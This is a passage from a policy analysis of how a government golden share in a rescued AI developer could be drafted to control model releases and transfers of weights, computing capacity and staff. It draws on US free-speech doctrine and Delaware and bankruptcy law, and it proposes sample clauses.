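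A veto over model releases could develop in the same way even if its terms never mention content. A minister who can refuse a model on vague grounds can ask for changes in return for consent, and those might include changes to how the model answers questions about the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* raises a similar concern about the United States. The think tank, a critic of the administration, finds it "easy to imagine" officials secretly making unconstitutional demands about content before they allow a release. It cites the president's order against "woke AI" as a reason for concern but gives no evidence that officials have made such a demand.

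The risk comes mainly from secret bargaining, so the share's terms should deal with that:

> The Secretary shall not make consent conditional on the opinions a model expresses or the lawful information it provides, except information that would materially contribute to one of the listed dangers. The Secretary shall publish every condition within 30 days, omitting only technical details that would themselves create such a danger.

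### Does the state need a share at all?

In June 2026 the US government restricted model releases by Anthropic and OpenAI without owning any part of either company. That is a strong objection to taking a golden share to control releases.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not quickly block foreigners alone, so it disabled the models for everyone. Two weeks later the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

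On 26 June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an order, although Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a wider release in early July. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and that the voluntary system is therefore a licensing system in practice.

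The government got what it wanted within hours from companies that did not need its money, and a golden share could hardly have worked faster. But the order's legal basis was doubtful, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued to have the order cancelled.

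Export law also leaves a gap, because it restricts foreigners' access to a model. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not identify its foreign users quickly enough. A developer that had recovered financially could build a reliable nationality check and keep selling a restricted model to all its American customers. A veto in the charter would apply to every release, including those to Americans.

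OpenAI's cooperation is weak evidence for a different reason. Like U.S. Steel at Granite City, OpenAI gave way to an administration it had many reasons to please. The June executive order expressly creates no licensing requirement, and according to an analysis in Just Security, courts would quickly stop any permit system without a basis in law. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but kept it secret. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered.

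A share would therefore give the state a firmer right over only one of roughly five leading American developers. If a rival could release an equally dangerous model the next day, the public would gain little from the veto and the rescued company would lose customers. A law covering every developer would be better than either a share or an improvised order. Anthropic itself proposed one in June 2026, under which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed safety tests. Until Congress passes such a law, a golden share is useful mainly for a developer whose models are ahead of its rivals' or whose weights would be especially dangerous if released.

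### The free-speech objection

A developer could also argue that a veto over releases violates the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block publication before a court has found the material unlawful. A requirement to get a minister's permission before publishing looks like a classic example.

The best-known precedent dates from the 1990s, when the State Department refused the mathematician Daniel Bernstein the export licence he needed to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal district court ruled that his source code was speech, because people write it and other people read it. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, goes further and argues that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, a test that most laws fail. It requires the government to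 show that a restriction is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling purpose.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written in 2024 about a Californian bill, replies that a model's weights are not much like Bernstein's program, because no human writes them or can read them. It argues that a safety law restricts weights because of what they can do, not because of any message, so courts should apply a milder test of whether the law serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech. It concedes that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would rightly fail.

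Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach a similar conclusion about weights. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model and the text that people produce with it. The protection for text matters here because a veto over paid access stops customers from using a tool for their own speech. Mark and Scher still expect courts to allow a licensing system for models if it has proper safeguards.

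The Supreme Court described those safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films. The board had to decide quickly and prove that a film it refused was unprotected, and a court had to be able to review the refusal promptly. Later cases added that officials need clear standards. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building protections for speech into any licensing of weights, because nobody knows how the courts will classify them.

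Requiring government approval for every release would do badly on these tests because it sets no standards or deadline. The 30-day right to oppose a release has both, and needs only a quick appeal in which the government bears the burden of proof. The veto over publishing weights restricts the material that is hardest to defend as speech, but it stops publication itself, so it needs the same appeal and a deadline. A European government would add much the same features to satisfy EU rules on special shares.

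The government would also argue that the company agreed to the veto in return for its rescue, but that argument may weaken with time. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution if they received American money to fight HIV and AIDS. The Court distinguished conditions that define what public money pays for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the programme. A veto over a developer's models looks more like the first kind while the developer still depends on the rescue. Once it has repaid the money and trained new models with private funds, its lawyers would say that the veto controls speech the public money doesn't pay for.

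The government's best answer is Snepp v. United States (1980). Frank Snepp, a CIA officer, had promised as a condition of his job to let the agency review anything he wrote about its work. After leaving, he published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The Supreme Court enforced the promise and took his profits, even though he no longer worked for the agency and the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. But Snepp had learned what he knew from the government, whereas a developer builds its own models. The comparison would be closest for a model that the company had trained on classified material or built for the armed forces.

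## Drafting a veto over sales of weights, computing capacity and staff

A ban on "sales" would not stop a developer from privately transferring its weights to another company. The developer could license the model, move it into a subsidiary, pledge it to a bank or let a larger company hire its researchers. The state would still hold its golden share after any of these deals, but the developer might have little left worth protecting.

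### What a Delaware board can sell on its own

Most large American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are Delaware companies, as is Intel. Section 271 of the Delaware Code's company law, *Sale, lease or exchange of assets; consideration; procedure*, requires directors to get approval from holders of a majority of the shares only if they sell, lease or exchange "all or substantially all" of the company's assets.

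The law does not define "substantially all". In Gimbel v. Signal Companies (1974), Delaware's Court of Chancery asked whether the assets were "quantitatively vital to the operation of the corporation", and whether the sale was out of the ordinary and substantially affected the company's existence and purpose. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, judges therefore look at the character of the assets as well as their value. A post on DealLawyers.com, *Del. Chancery Addresses “Substantially All” Issue in Asset Deal Challenge* (2023), calls the results unpredictable. The court let Signal sell an oil business that made up 26% of its assets. In 1981 it required a shareholder vote before another company could sell a subsidiary that made up 51% of its assets. In 2004, however, it let Hollinger International sell the Telegraph newspapers, roughly half its business, without a shareholder vote.

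Selling or licensing one model's weights would rarely meet this test. A large developer usually has several models, and if it licenses one, it can keep the original files and continue serving the same customers. Even if a shareholder vote were required, the state would not have a veto. In the example company, the state owns 15% of the shares three years after the rescue, so the other shareholders could approve a sale without it.

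### Wording that a court has enforced

A charter can go further than section 271, and Delaware's courts will enforce it. Stream TV Networks, a developer of glasses-free 3D screens, had a class of shares controlled by its founding family. Its charter required that class's approval for any "sale, lease or other disposition" of substantially all the company's assets, and for exclusive licences covering substantially all its intellectual property.

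By early 2020 Stream had defaulted on loans secured by all its assets. Two outside directors agreed to transfer those assets to SeeCubic, a new company set up by the lenders, who would cancel the debt in return. The family objected that nobody had asked for its consent. The Court of Chancery upheld the transfer because it thought the charter merely repeated section 271, which it read as letting an insolvent company hand its assets to lenders without a shareholder vote.

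The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Stream TV Networks, Inc. v. SeeCubic, Inc.* (2022). The judges treated the charter as a contract, looked up "disposition" in several dictionaries and held that the word covered this transfer. They also held that section 271 has no exception for insolvent companies.

A golden share that covers any "other disposition" could therefore apply to deals that would not normally be called sales. It should name the weights rather than copy the phrase "substantially all", which would bring back the uncertainty of section 271.

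### Pledging the weights to a lender

Delaware's legislature narrowed the effect of the Stream ruling a year later by amending section 272 (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2023). A lender can now sell a company's pledged assets without a shareholder vote. The company's board can also arrange such a sale without a vote, as long as the assets are worth no more than the debt that the sale clears. A charter veto that took effect on or after 1 August 2023 does not apply to these sales unless it "expressly so requires". A new golden share that used only Stream's wording would probably not cover a deal like the one Stream's founders defeated.

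Express wording may not be enough either, because a charter does not bind a lender in the way it binds the company. The Supreme Court noted that nobody in the Stream case had argued that a foreclosure through the courts needs a shareholder vote. It is safer for the state to stop the pledge than to fight the lender afterwards, and section 272 allows a charter to restrict pledges:

> The company shall not pledge any listed weights or use them as security without the Secretary's written consent. The Secretary's rights also apply to transactions described in section 272(b) of the Delaware General Corporation Law.

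This makes borrowing more expensive. The Court of Chancery warned that a shareholder vote would weaken a lender's security, because the shareholders of a failing company have no reason to approve the loss of its assets. A lender would worry about a minister's veto for a similar reason. If the example company borrows $10 billion and lenders charge one percentage point more because they cannot take the weights, the clause costs $100 million a year. That would hurt a newly rescued company but is a small expense for one worth $400 billion, which could probably borrow without pledging anything. This part of the veto becomes cheaper as the company recovers, so its managers have less reason to fight it. Until then, the company can still pledge its chips, buildings and customer payments.

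### Licences and subsidiaries

Under an exclusive licence, a developer still owns the model but promises not to let anyone except the licensee use it, and sometimes not to use it itself. For the state, this can be as serious as a sale. Stream's charter covered exclusive licences, but a veto limited to those would leave a large gap, because a non-exclusive licensee can also receive a copy of the weights. The risk of theft or misuse is much the same whether or not the licence is exclusive.

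The veto clause should cover "any licence, exclusive or not, that gives another person a copy of the weights or the ability to make one". This would affect ordinary partnerships, because cloud companies often run a developer's models on their own machines for their own customers, and Microsoft has built OpenAI's models into many of its products. The government could exempt named cloud companies that meet a security standard and promise not to use the weights for anything else. Even so, each new partner would have to wait for approval and might offer less because the government could refuse.

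The developer can also use a subsidiary to get around the veto. Under section 271, a company can move assets into a wholly owned subsidiary without a vote, unless its charter says otherwise, and then sell the subsidiary's shares. A court counts the subsidiary's assets as the company's own when deciding whether the company has sold substantially all its assets, so this method does not help a company sell everything without a vote. But the board can sell one model this way and argue that it sold shares, not weights. The subsidiary can also issue new shares to the buyer, so that the company gives up control without selling any of its own shares in the subsidiary. If the subsidiary has 100 shares and issues 300 new ones to a buyer, the buyer owns 75% of it.

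The veto should bind "the company and every subsidiary" and cover any deal that gives an outsider shares in a subsidiary that holds the weights. The state could still allow transfers within the group, as it does at Rolls-Royce, if each subsidiary that receives the weights adopts the same veto in its own charter. The main drawback is that this would restrict joint ventures. A developer that wanted to run its models abroad through a company half-owned by a local partner would need the state's consent if that company held the weights.

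### Computing contracts

When Microsoft hired most of the AI developer Inflection's staff in 2024, it also took over access to computing clusters, according to *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's competition regulator, the CMA. Inflection had worked with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave to build what it called one of the largest clusters in the world. Five months after the deal, Inflection limited how many messages free users could send its chatbot, Pi, to reduce the strain on its chips. The transfer may not have caused the shortage, because Inflection was also moving its business towards corporate customers. But a developer that keeps its weights may still be unable to serve its users if it gives up its computing capacity.

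The veto could cover any decision to "assign, sublet or end early contracts for more than 20% of the group's computing capacity in any 12 months". A percentage works better than a fixed number of chips because a developer's capacity can grow several times over in three years.

The wording leaves out contracts that expire. If the company needed consent to let a contract end, the state could force it to keep renting old chips at high prices, and the cloud company might refuse to renew anyway. Six months' notice before a large contract expires would give officials time to talk to both sides. At the time of the rescue, the state should also ask the main cloud companies to promise in writing not to accept a transfer without the state's consent, since the developer's charter does not bind them.

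A growing developer will often want to rearrange its computing contracts, so this veto, unlike the limit on pledges, becomes more of a nuisance after the company recovers. That makes it a good candidate for an end date.

### Licence-and-hire deals

Microsoft did not buy Inflection. It hired almost the whole team, including two founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and made several agreements with the company that remained:

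- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology.
- It made a separate payment, in return for which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring.
- It increased an existing line of credit to Inflection.
- It lent some of the former staff back to Inflection for technical help during a transition.

The regulator removed the prices from its published decision. A Reuters report carried by LexisNexis put the deal at $650 million.

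Google used a similar structure in July 2025. OpenAI had offered $3 billion for Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool, but OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate expired (Fortune, 2025). Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff. Reuters' *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal* reports that Google paid that sum for a non-exclusive licence and took no shares. ETCentric's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf Following Google Licensing Deal* reports that the start-up Cognition agreed to buy the rest of the company days later.

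A government veto over any sale of Windsurf could have blocked OpenAI's offer and Cognition's purchase, but not the deal in which Google hired the founders and licensed the technology. Stream's wording would not have covered that deal either, because Google's licence was not exclusive.

The largest case so far involves the chip start-up Groq. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other executives. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives the price as $17 billion, although Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s $20 Billion Groq Deal Queried by Warren, Blumenthal* (2026) had put it at $20 billion.

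### Why competition law is a poor substitute

Competition regulators have begun to treat these deals more like takeovers. Microsoft told the British regulator that it had only hired people who individually chose to resign, and that the deal did not depend on how many accepted. The regulator looked instead at the result, reasoning that the team is the core of the business because AI technology soon becomes obsolete unless people keep developing it. It concluded that hiring a team with the relevant knowledge could count as a merger even if the buyer took nothing else.

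Yet it cleared the deal, because Pi had few users and rivals did not see it as a serious threat. A failing AI developer might look equally harmless to a competition regulator, even if its weights were dangerous in the wrong hands.

American regulators have moved more slowly. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in January 2026 that his agency was beginning to examine such deals. *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), by the law firm Mintz, notes that they often avoid formal merger review. The Justice Department opened an inquiry into the Groq deal shortly after Nvidia announced it and was still investigating nine months later, long after Groq's executives had changed jobs. The department could seek fines but is unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*.

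EquityZen, a marketplace for shares in private companies, reports that some start-ups' charters now treat a "Material IP License" or a "Personnel Transfer" as a sale of the company, so private investors can claim the payout they would have received in a sale. A state that wants to keep the weights secure needs the right to block the transaction, because a payout would only compensate it financially.

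### Why no veto can hold the staff

A golden share cannot block resignations, because resigning is the employee's decision, not the company's. American courts do not order people to keep working for an employer. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, also refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs. The board reinstated him within days. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so hiring the staff would have given it most of what it later obtained from Inflection, without OpenAI's approval. A government rescuing a developer should therefore read the company's existing licences before it drafts a veto over new ones.

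The state can still make a mass departure less attractive to the buyer. Microsoft said it took a licence so that its new employees could use what they had learned at Inflection without risking a lawsuit. Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring served a similar purpose. Inflection had to agree to both, so a golden share could have blocked them. A suitable clause would stop the company from giving up claims against anyone who hires more than 20 of its research staff within six months.

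Under that clause, the state can stop the company from promising not to sue, but it cannot make the company sue, and federal claims over stolen trade secrets expire after three years. A rival could also avoid the clause by hiring only 19 people, including the most important ones. Naming key employees in the charter would prevent this, but the charter is public, so recruiters at other companies could use the names.

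The company can give its researchers shares that they lose if they leave early, and the veto can stop it from waiving that condition for a group moving to the same buyer. A rich competitor can still pay the researchers for the shares they lose. These clauses also make it harder for the company's founders and investors to arrange a licence-and-hire deal if the business fails again.

### A clause for the example company

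The following clause combines these rules. "Listed dangers" has the same meaning as in the veto over model releases.

> 1. Without the Secretary's written consent, neither the Company nor any subsidiary may:
>
> (a) sell, license, pledge or otherwise dispose of a Listed Asset, or give anyone outside the group a copy of one;
>
> (b) let anyone outside the group acquire shares in a subsidiary that holds a Listed Asset;
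>
> (c) assign, sublet or end early contracts for more than 20% of the group's computing capacity in any 12 months;
>
> (d) sell or license other technology for more than $1 billion, counting all connected payments over 24 months;
>
> (e) give up claims against anyone who hires more than 20 of its research staff within six months.
>
> 2. The Listed Assets are the weights of Model A and Model B, the code and data needed to train them, and the weights of any later model that meets the published threshold.
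>
> 3. The Secretary may refuse consent only if the transaction would make a listed danger more likely or interrupt a service on which the government relies.
>
> 4. The Secretary must decide within 45 days of a complete request. If the Secretary does not, the Company may proceed under (c), (d) or (e). Under (a) or (b) it must wait, but it may ask a court to order a decision within two weeks.
>
> 5. This clause applies to transactions described in section 272(b) of the Delaware General Corporation Law. It does not apply to non-exclusive access to a model on the Company's own servers, or to hosting by an approved cloud company.

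The value threshold applies only to technology that is not on the list. A low price does not make a transfer of weights safe, and a company could give a copy to an ally for almost nothing. The threshold applies to the total of connected payments because a buyer can divide the price between licence fees, cloud credits and a loan.

A fixed threshold becomes stricter as the company grows. At the rescue, $1 billion is 1.7% of the example company's value, but three years later it is 0.25%, and the company would need consent for fairly routine deals. The state could offer to raise the threshold each year in line with the company's revenue. The state would give up little control, because sales of the named assets would still need its consent at any price.

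### Testing the clause on a $5 billion licence

Three years after the rescue, a rival developer offers the example company $5 billion for a ten-year exclusive licence to Model B, including a copy of the weights. The price is 1.25% of the company's value. Several plausible vetoes would not cover this deal.

| Rule | Does the licence need consent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Section 271 | No | One of several models is not "substantially all" of the company |
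| Veto over any "sale" of weights | Probably not | The company still owns Model B |
| Stream's wording | Probably not | The licence covers only part of the company's technology |
| Veto over deals above 5% of the company's value | No | The threshold has risen from $3 billion at the rescue to $20 billion |
| The clause above | Yes | It names Model B and covers any licence |

An Intel-style warrant would not block the licence, but the $12 billion cost calculated earlier for the example company would make the licence unprofitable at this price.

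If the company files a complete request on 1 March, the secretary must decide by 15 April. She would need to know where the rival plans to keep the weights, who could copy them and whether the rival may pass them on. If the rival's security is good and the licence creates no other listed danger, she must consent, even if she dislikes the idea of one developer controlling both companies' best models, which is a matter for competition law.

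If the rival's security is poor, she can refuse the sale, or consent on condition that Model B stays on the example company's servers. The rival would still get exclusive use of the model but no copy of the weights. It might say it could not adapt the model properly without the weights and offer only $3 billion, in which case the condition would cost the company $2 billion.

The companies could also replace the exclusive licence with ordinary paid access, which the clause exempts. The rival could then train its own model on Model B's answers, a technique called distillation. The copy would probably be less capable than the original, but the secretary could do nothing about it under this clause. The company's terms of service could forbid distillation, but the company would have to notice it and want to stop it.

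The rival could instead abandon the licence and offer jobs to the forty people who know how to train the next model. The clause would stop the company from transferring Model B's weights or promising not to sue, but it would not stop those forty people from accepting the offers.

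## Keeping the share in force through repayment, merger and a second insolvency

A golden share's vetoes last only as long as the share does. A recovered company that dislikes them can try to end the share by redeeming it, merging into another company or moving to a state with different law. A second insolvency could also end it, even if nobody intended that.

### Repayment and redemption

Under section 151 of Delaware's company law, a charter may let the company redeem a share, let the holder demand redemption, or provide for redemption when a stated event occurs. The company cannot redeem the share without the holder's agreement unless the charter gives it that right. The state should keep the decision to redeem for itself, as the British government does at Rolls-Royce.

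The company may propose a compromise that lets it redeem the share for a fixed sum, say $600 million. If the example company's managers think the vetoes reduce its value by 1%, removing them is worth $600 million at the rescue and $4 billion after the recovery, so they would redeem the share as soon as they could.

Even without a right to redeem the share, the company will argue that it has repaid its debt and that the state should give up the share, as a bank gives up its security when a borrower repays. It will also point out that its shareholders accepted the vetoes under pressure, its rivals operate without them, and its newer investors never received public money. Taxpayers, it will add, have done well, because the state's $12 billion has become $60 billion.

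The state would answer that repayment does not reduce the danger. If stolen weights could help someone attack a power grid, they could do so whether or not the company is solvent. Recovery may increase the danger, because a richer company can train more capable models. The veto was also part of what the state received in return for the rescue. Without it, the state might have asked for 30% of the shares instead of 20%.

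Vetoes that protect the state's money, such as a limit on dividends, should end when the state has been repaid, as the company argues. The state has the better argument for keeping a veto over transferring dangerous weights. But even for the financial vetoes, "repayment" is a poor trigger if the state bought shares, as it did in the example, because the company then has no debt to repay. The two sides could disagree about whether repayment meant selling all the shares or only enough to recover $12 billion.

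Ending the share on a fixed date is clearer than ending it after a specified event, but nobody can know in the week of a rescue how long the danger will last. An event can follow the danger more closely, provided a court can check whether it has happened. The best event to choose is a law that gives the government the same power over every developer. British ministers gave up several special shares when they believed other laws had made them unnecessary.

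The state could also review the share every five years. If the share ends unless the secretary renews it, the company needs only one distracted or friendly secretary. If it continues unless she surrenders it, she has to take a decision that she can be asked to defend. A clause could read:

> The Company may not redeem the Share or convert it into other stock. Repayment of public assistance, a sale of the government's other shares or a stock-market listing does not end the Share. It ends if the Secretary lawfully surrenders it, or if a court declares that federal law gives the government equivalent powers over all developers of comparable models.

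### Amending the charter

A company's board normally proposes a charter amendment, and holders of a majority of the votes approve it. If the amendment would adversely change the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of a class of shares, section 242(b)(2) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* also requires approval by a majority of that class, even if the charter gives it no vote. If the golden share forms a class of its own, the state can block such an amendment by itself.

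The state could lose this protection through careless drafting. If the golden share is only one series within a larger class of preferred stock, the whole class votes together on any amendment that harms all of it, and other investors could outvote the state.

The charter should also describe the veto as a right of the share, not as a general rule for the company. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that holders of non-voting shares in Fox and Snap had no class vote on amendments that protected company officers from some lawsuits, because the right to sue those officers was not a special right of their class. Managers could make the same argument about a general rule that mentions the secretary's consent.

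### How a merger can remove the share

Delaware's courts treat each section of the company law separately, so a merger that satisfies the merger section need not also satisfy the rules on charter amendments. The 1989 decision in Warner Communications applied this principle. Time had bought about half of Warner's ordinary shares and planned to acquire the rest through a merger. The broadcaster BHC held Warner preferred stock, which the merger would replace with Time preferred stock. Warner's charter required the consent of two thirds of BHC's class of stock to "amend, alter or repeal" any provision in a way that harmed the class.

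Chancellor Allen (1989), in *Warner Communications Inc. v. Chris-Craft Industries, Inc.*, ruled that BHC had no veto because any harm would come from the exchange of shares in the merger, and the charter amendment would only bring the charter into line afterwards. He also noted that paying off shareholders in cash through a merger is not a redemption. A charter that only forbade the company to redeem the golden share would therefore not stop a merger that paid the government $1 for it.

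Nine years later, a few extra words in a charter led to a different result. Avatex, a company in poor financial condition, planned to merge into an empty subsidiary. The merger would turn Avatex's preferred stock into ordinary shares and end its special rights. But the charter required two-thirds consent from one group of preferred shareholders for any harmful amendment or repeal, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Chief Justice Veasey (1998), in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp*, held that those words gave the group a vote on the merger.

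The Avatex wording is still too weak for a golden share. The preferred shareholders in that case accepted that they would have no vote if the merger paid them cash. That may be reasonable for an investor, but a government that receives $1 in cash loses its veto. Veasey explained that a charter can give a class a vote on any merger. The government should ask for a veto over every merger that does not preserve its share.

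A company can also keep its charter and put a new parent company above itself, as UPS did in 1999. UPS's charter required a special majority to change one article, but the Court of Chancery held that the requirement did not apply, partly because the charter technically remained unchanged. If an AI developer did the same, the golden share might stay with the old company while the new parent trained the next model.

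A parent that owns at least 90% of each class of shares entitled to vote on a merger can also use a short procedure. Potter Anderson's law-firm summary of a 2008 ruling, *Matulich v. Aegis Communications Group, Inc*, distinguishes a contractual right to consent to a merger from a statutory right to vote on it. The golden share should carry both rights. A buyer could not then use the short procedure without owning the golden share, which the government would never sell to it.

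### Moving to another state

A Delaware company can convert into a Nevada company. Until 2022 every shareholder had to agree, but now a majority of the votes is normally enough.

The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, proposed such a move to Nevada in 2024. Its chief executive held about 49% of the votes, and its charter required two thirds of the votes to amend or repeal certain articles. In *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc*, Vice Chancellor Fioravanti (2024) ruled that a simple majority could approve the conversion, because adopting a new charter for the Nevada company did not count as amending the old one. He also cited a 1992 case in which the words "or otherwise" alone had failed to give preferred shareholders a vote on a merger.

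If a company was incorporated before August 2022, Delaware law normally applies its charter's restrictions on mergers to conversions as well. If the developer was incorporated later, its charter has to mention conversions expressly. The earlier draft clause against moving the company abroad would not prevent a conversion into a Nevada company, because it covers only moves out of the United States.

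One clause can deal with both mergers and moves:

> The Company shall not take part in a merger, consolidation, conversion or reorganisation unless the Secretary consents in writing or, immediately afterwards, holds a share with the same rights in the surviving company and in any new parent. This applies even if the transaction would convert the Share into cash. The Share also carries a separate class vote on any such transaction.

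This clause allows a takeover if the buyer accepts the golden share. But a large technology company would worry that the vetoes might extend to all its own models. The state could limit the parent's golden share to the developer's listed weights and any models built from them.

### Charter or contract?

The state could put its vetoes in a contract with the company instead. Directors can sign a contract in one evening, whereas a charter amendment normally needs a shareholder vote. The legal status of such contracts was uncertain until recently.

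In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company agreed to get approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, before taking 18 kinds of decision, from adopting a budget to changing its name. A shareholder sued in 2023, and the following year the Delaware Court of Chancery held that these vetoes were void because state law leaves management to the board unless the charter provides otherwise.

Delaware's legislature responded with section 122(18) of the *General Corporation Law*, which took effect in August 2024. A company may now promise a current or future shareholder that it will not take certain actions without consent. The promise is unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter or if Delaware law would not allow it in a charter.

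The new section did not apply to the Moelis case, which was already under way. Bloomberg Government's *Moelis Founder's Veto Rights Restored by Delaware Top Court* (2026) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court restored the founder's vetoes in January 2026. The judges reasoned that the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation of Stockholder Agreement* (2026). The vetoes were therefore at most "voidable", meaning valid until a court set them aside, and the shareholder had sued too late.

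The Delaware Supreme Court applied that ruling again on 7 May 2026, in *BRP Group, Inc. v. Wagner*. A shareholder had waited more than three years to challenge vetoes in an insurance broker's agreement, and she conceded that her general challenge to them was too late. But the court distinguished this from a challenge to a particular use of a veto. Time may therefore protect a state's veto from a general challenge by shareholders, though they could still sue over each refusal.

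Vice Chancellor Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, concluded in June that the Moelis ruling does not limit the number or detail of vetoes in a charter, which helps a government that wants many of them. But he doubted that a share's terms could oblige a company to do something. Section 122(18) expressly allows a company to make such promises by contract, so a commitment to keep paying for a safety team belongs there.

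A government should avoid two terms of the agreement in the Goosehead case. The founders' vetoes ended if they owned less than 10% of the shares, and a state would fall below that threshold after selling most of its stake. A settlement also let the board act without the founders' consent when this was necessary to meet its duties to the company. A recovered developer's board might claim that any profitable release was necessary to meet those duties.

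The government should write its rights into both a contract and the company's charter. The contract can take effect on the night of the rescue, and the charter provisions should follow before the company receives all the money. If the existing charter lets the board create new preferred stock, the board can issue the golden share immediately without a shareholder vote. The contract is also a backup if the company converts from a Delaware corporation to one in another state, because its obligations survive the conversion but its Delaware charter does not.

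A charter can declare acts without the state's consent void, as U.S. Steel's does, but a buyer might rely on section 124 of Delaware's company law, which says an act is not invalid merely because the company lacked the power to do it. A shareholder can ask a court to stop the act, and the court may set aside a contract if all parties to the contract are also parties to the case and the result is fair. The state should therefore sue before a transfer.

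### A veto over filing for bankruptcy

American bankruptcy lawyers use "golden share" more narrowly, to mean a share that lets a lender stop the borrower from filing for bankruptcy. A state might want the same power because a bankruptcy could put the developer's model weights up for sale.

In 2015 a lender to Intervention Energy, an oil and gas company in default, demanded the right to block a bankruptcy filing in return for more time. It paid $1 for one ownership unit, and the company changed its rules so that every owner had to approve a filing. The company filed in 2016 without the lender's approval. A federal bankruptcy judge in Delaware held the restriction void because federal policy protects a company's right to seek bankruptcy. The lender was in substance a creditor and owed no duty to anyone but itself.

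A federal appeals court reached a different result in Franchise Services of North America (2018). An investment bank's subsidiary had invested $15 million in a car-rental company in exchange for preferred stock with a veto over bankruptcy. The court enforced the veto because the subsidiary was a genuine shareholder, even though the bank also claimed $3 million in unpaid fees. But in 2020 a Delaware bankruptcy judge declined to follow this approach and let the manufacturer Pace Industries stay in bankruptcy over a preferred shareholder's objection.

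The state in the example company would resemble the investor in Franchise Services while it owned 20 million ordinary shares. If it sold them and kept only the golden share, that comparison would be much weaker. A state that had lent money instead of buying shares would look even more like Intervention Energy's lender. The Moelis ruling does not settle whether federal law allows a veto over bankruptcy filings. One of Moelis's 18 vetoes covered such filings, but the court was deciding only what Delaware law allows.

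Such a veto would have limited use anyway, because creditors can ask a court to put a company into bankruptcy without the company's consent. The state would do better to ask for ten days' notice of a planned filing, with an exception for emergencies, and to focus on what happens to the weights afterwards.

### Sales and reorganisation in bankruptcy

Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell assets with a judge's approval. Under certain conditions, the buyer takes them free of other people's interests in them. Judges usually allow these sales without the shareholder vote that state law would require. In 2009 General Motors used Section 363 to sell most of its business to a new company within six weeks of filing for bankruptcy.

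A sale like that could leave the golden share in an empty company while the buyer took the weights. The state could argue that its veto still applied, but unpaid creditors and employees would press the judge to approve the best offer. If the company reorganised instead, the plan could cancel all its old shares, including the golden one. The company might also ask the judge to let it abandon the contract with the state, which would leave the state with a claim for damages.

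The state could take the weights as security for its rescue loan. As a secured lender, it could object to a sale that did not protect its claim, and it could usually bid the amount it was owed instead of paying cash. But this security would end when the company repaid the loan, so it would not help if the company failed again ten years later.

A rule in the rescue law would be stronger because it could bind the buyer as well as the company. Broadcasting already works this way: a buyer of a bankrupt broadcaster needs the Federal Communications Commission's approval to take over its licences. Congress could write:

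> No sale or reorganisation plan under the Bankruptcy Code may transfer a Listed Asset without the Secretary's consent. The Secretary shall decide within 14 days of a complete request. Every recipient shall hold the asset subject to the same restrictions, and any reorganised company shall issue the Secretary a new share with the same rights.

The shorter deadline matters because a bankrupt developer may not have enough cash to keep its computers running for the 45 days that the earlier clause on asset sales gives the secretary. Creditors would still object that the veto reduces what they recover.

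If the company needs public money again, the government regains the bargaining power it had in the first rescue and can make its loan conditional on a new golden share in whatever company comes out of bankruptcy. It cannot do that if a rich buyer is ready to pay for the weights, so a rule that keeps the share in force has to exist before the second failure.

### Listing on a stock market

A private company's preferred stock often converts automatically into ordinary shares when the company lists on a stock exchange, which ends the stock's special vetoes. If a developer's lawyers copied these standard terms into the golden share, the state could lose its veto when the developer listed. The redemption clause above prevents this by ruling out conversion and stating that a listing does not end the share.

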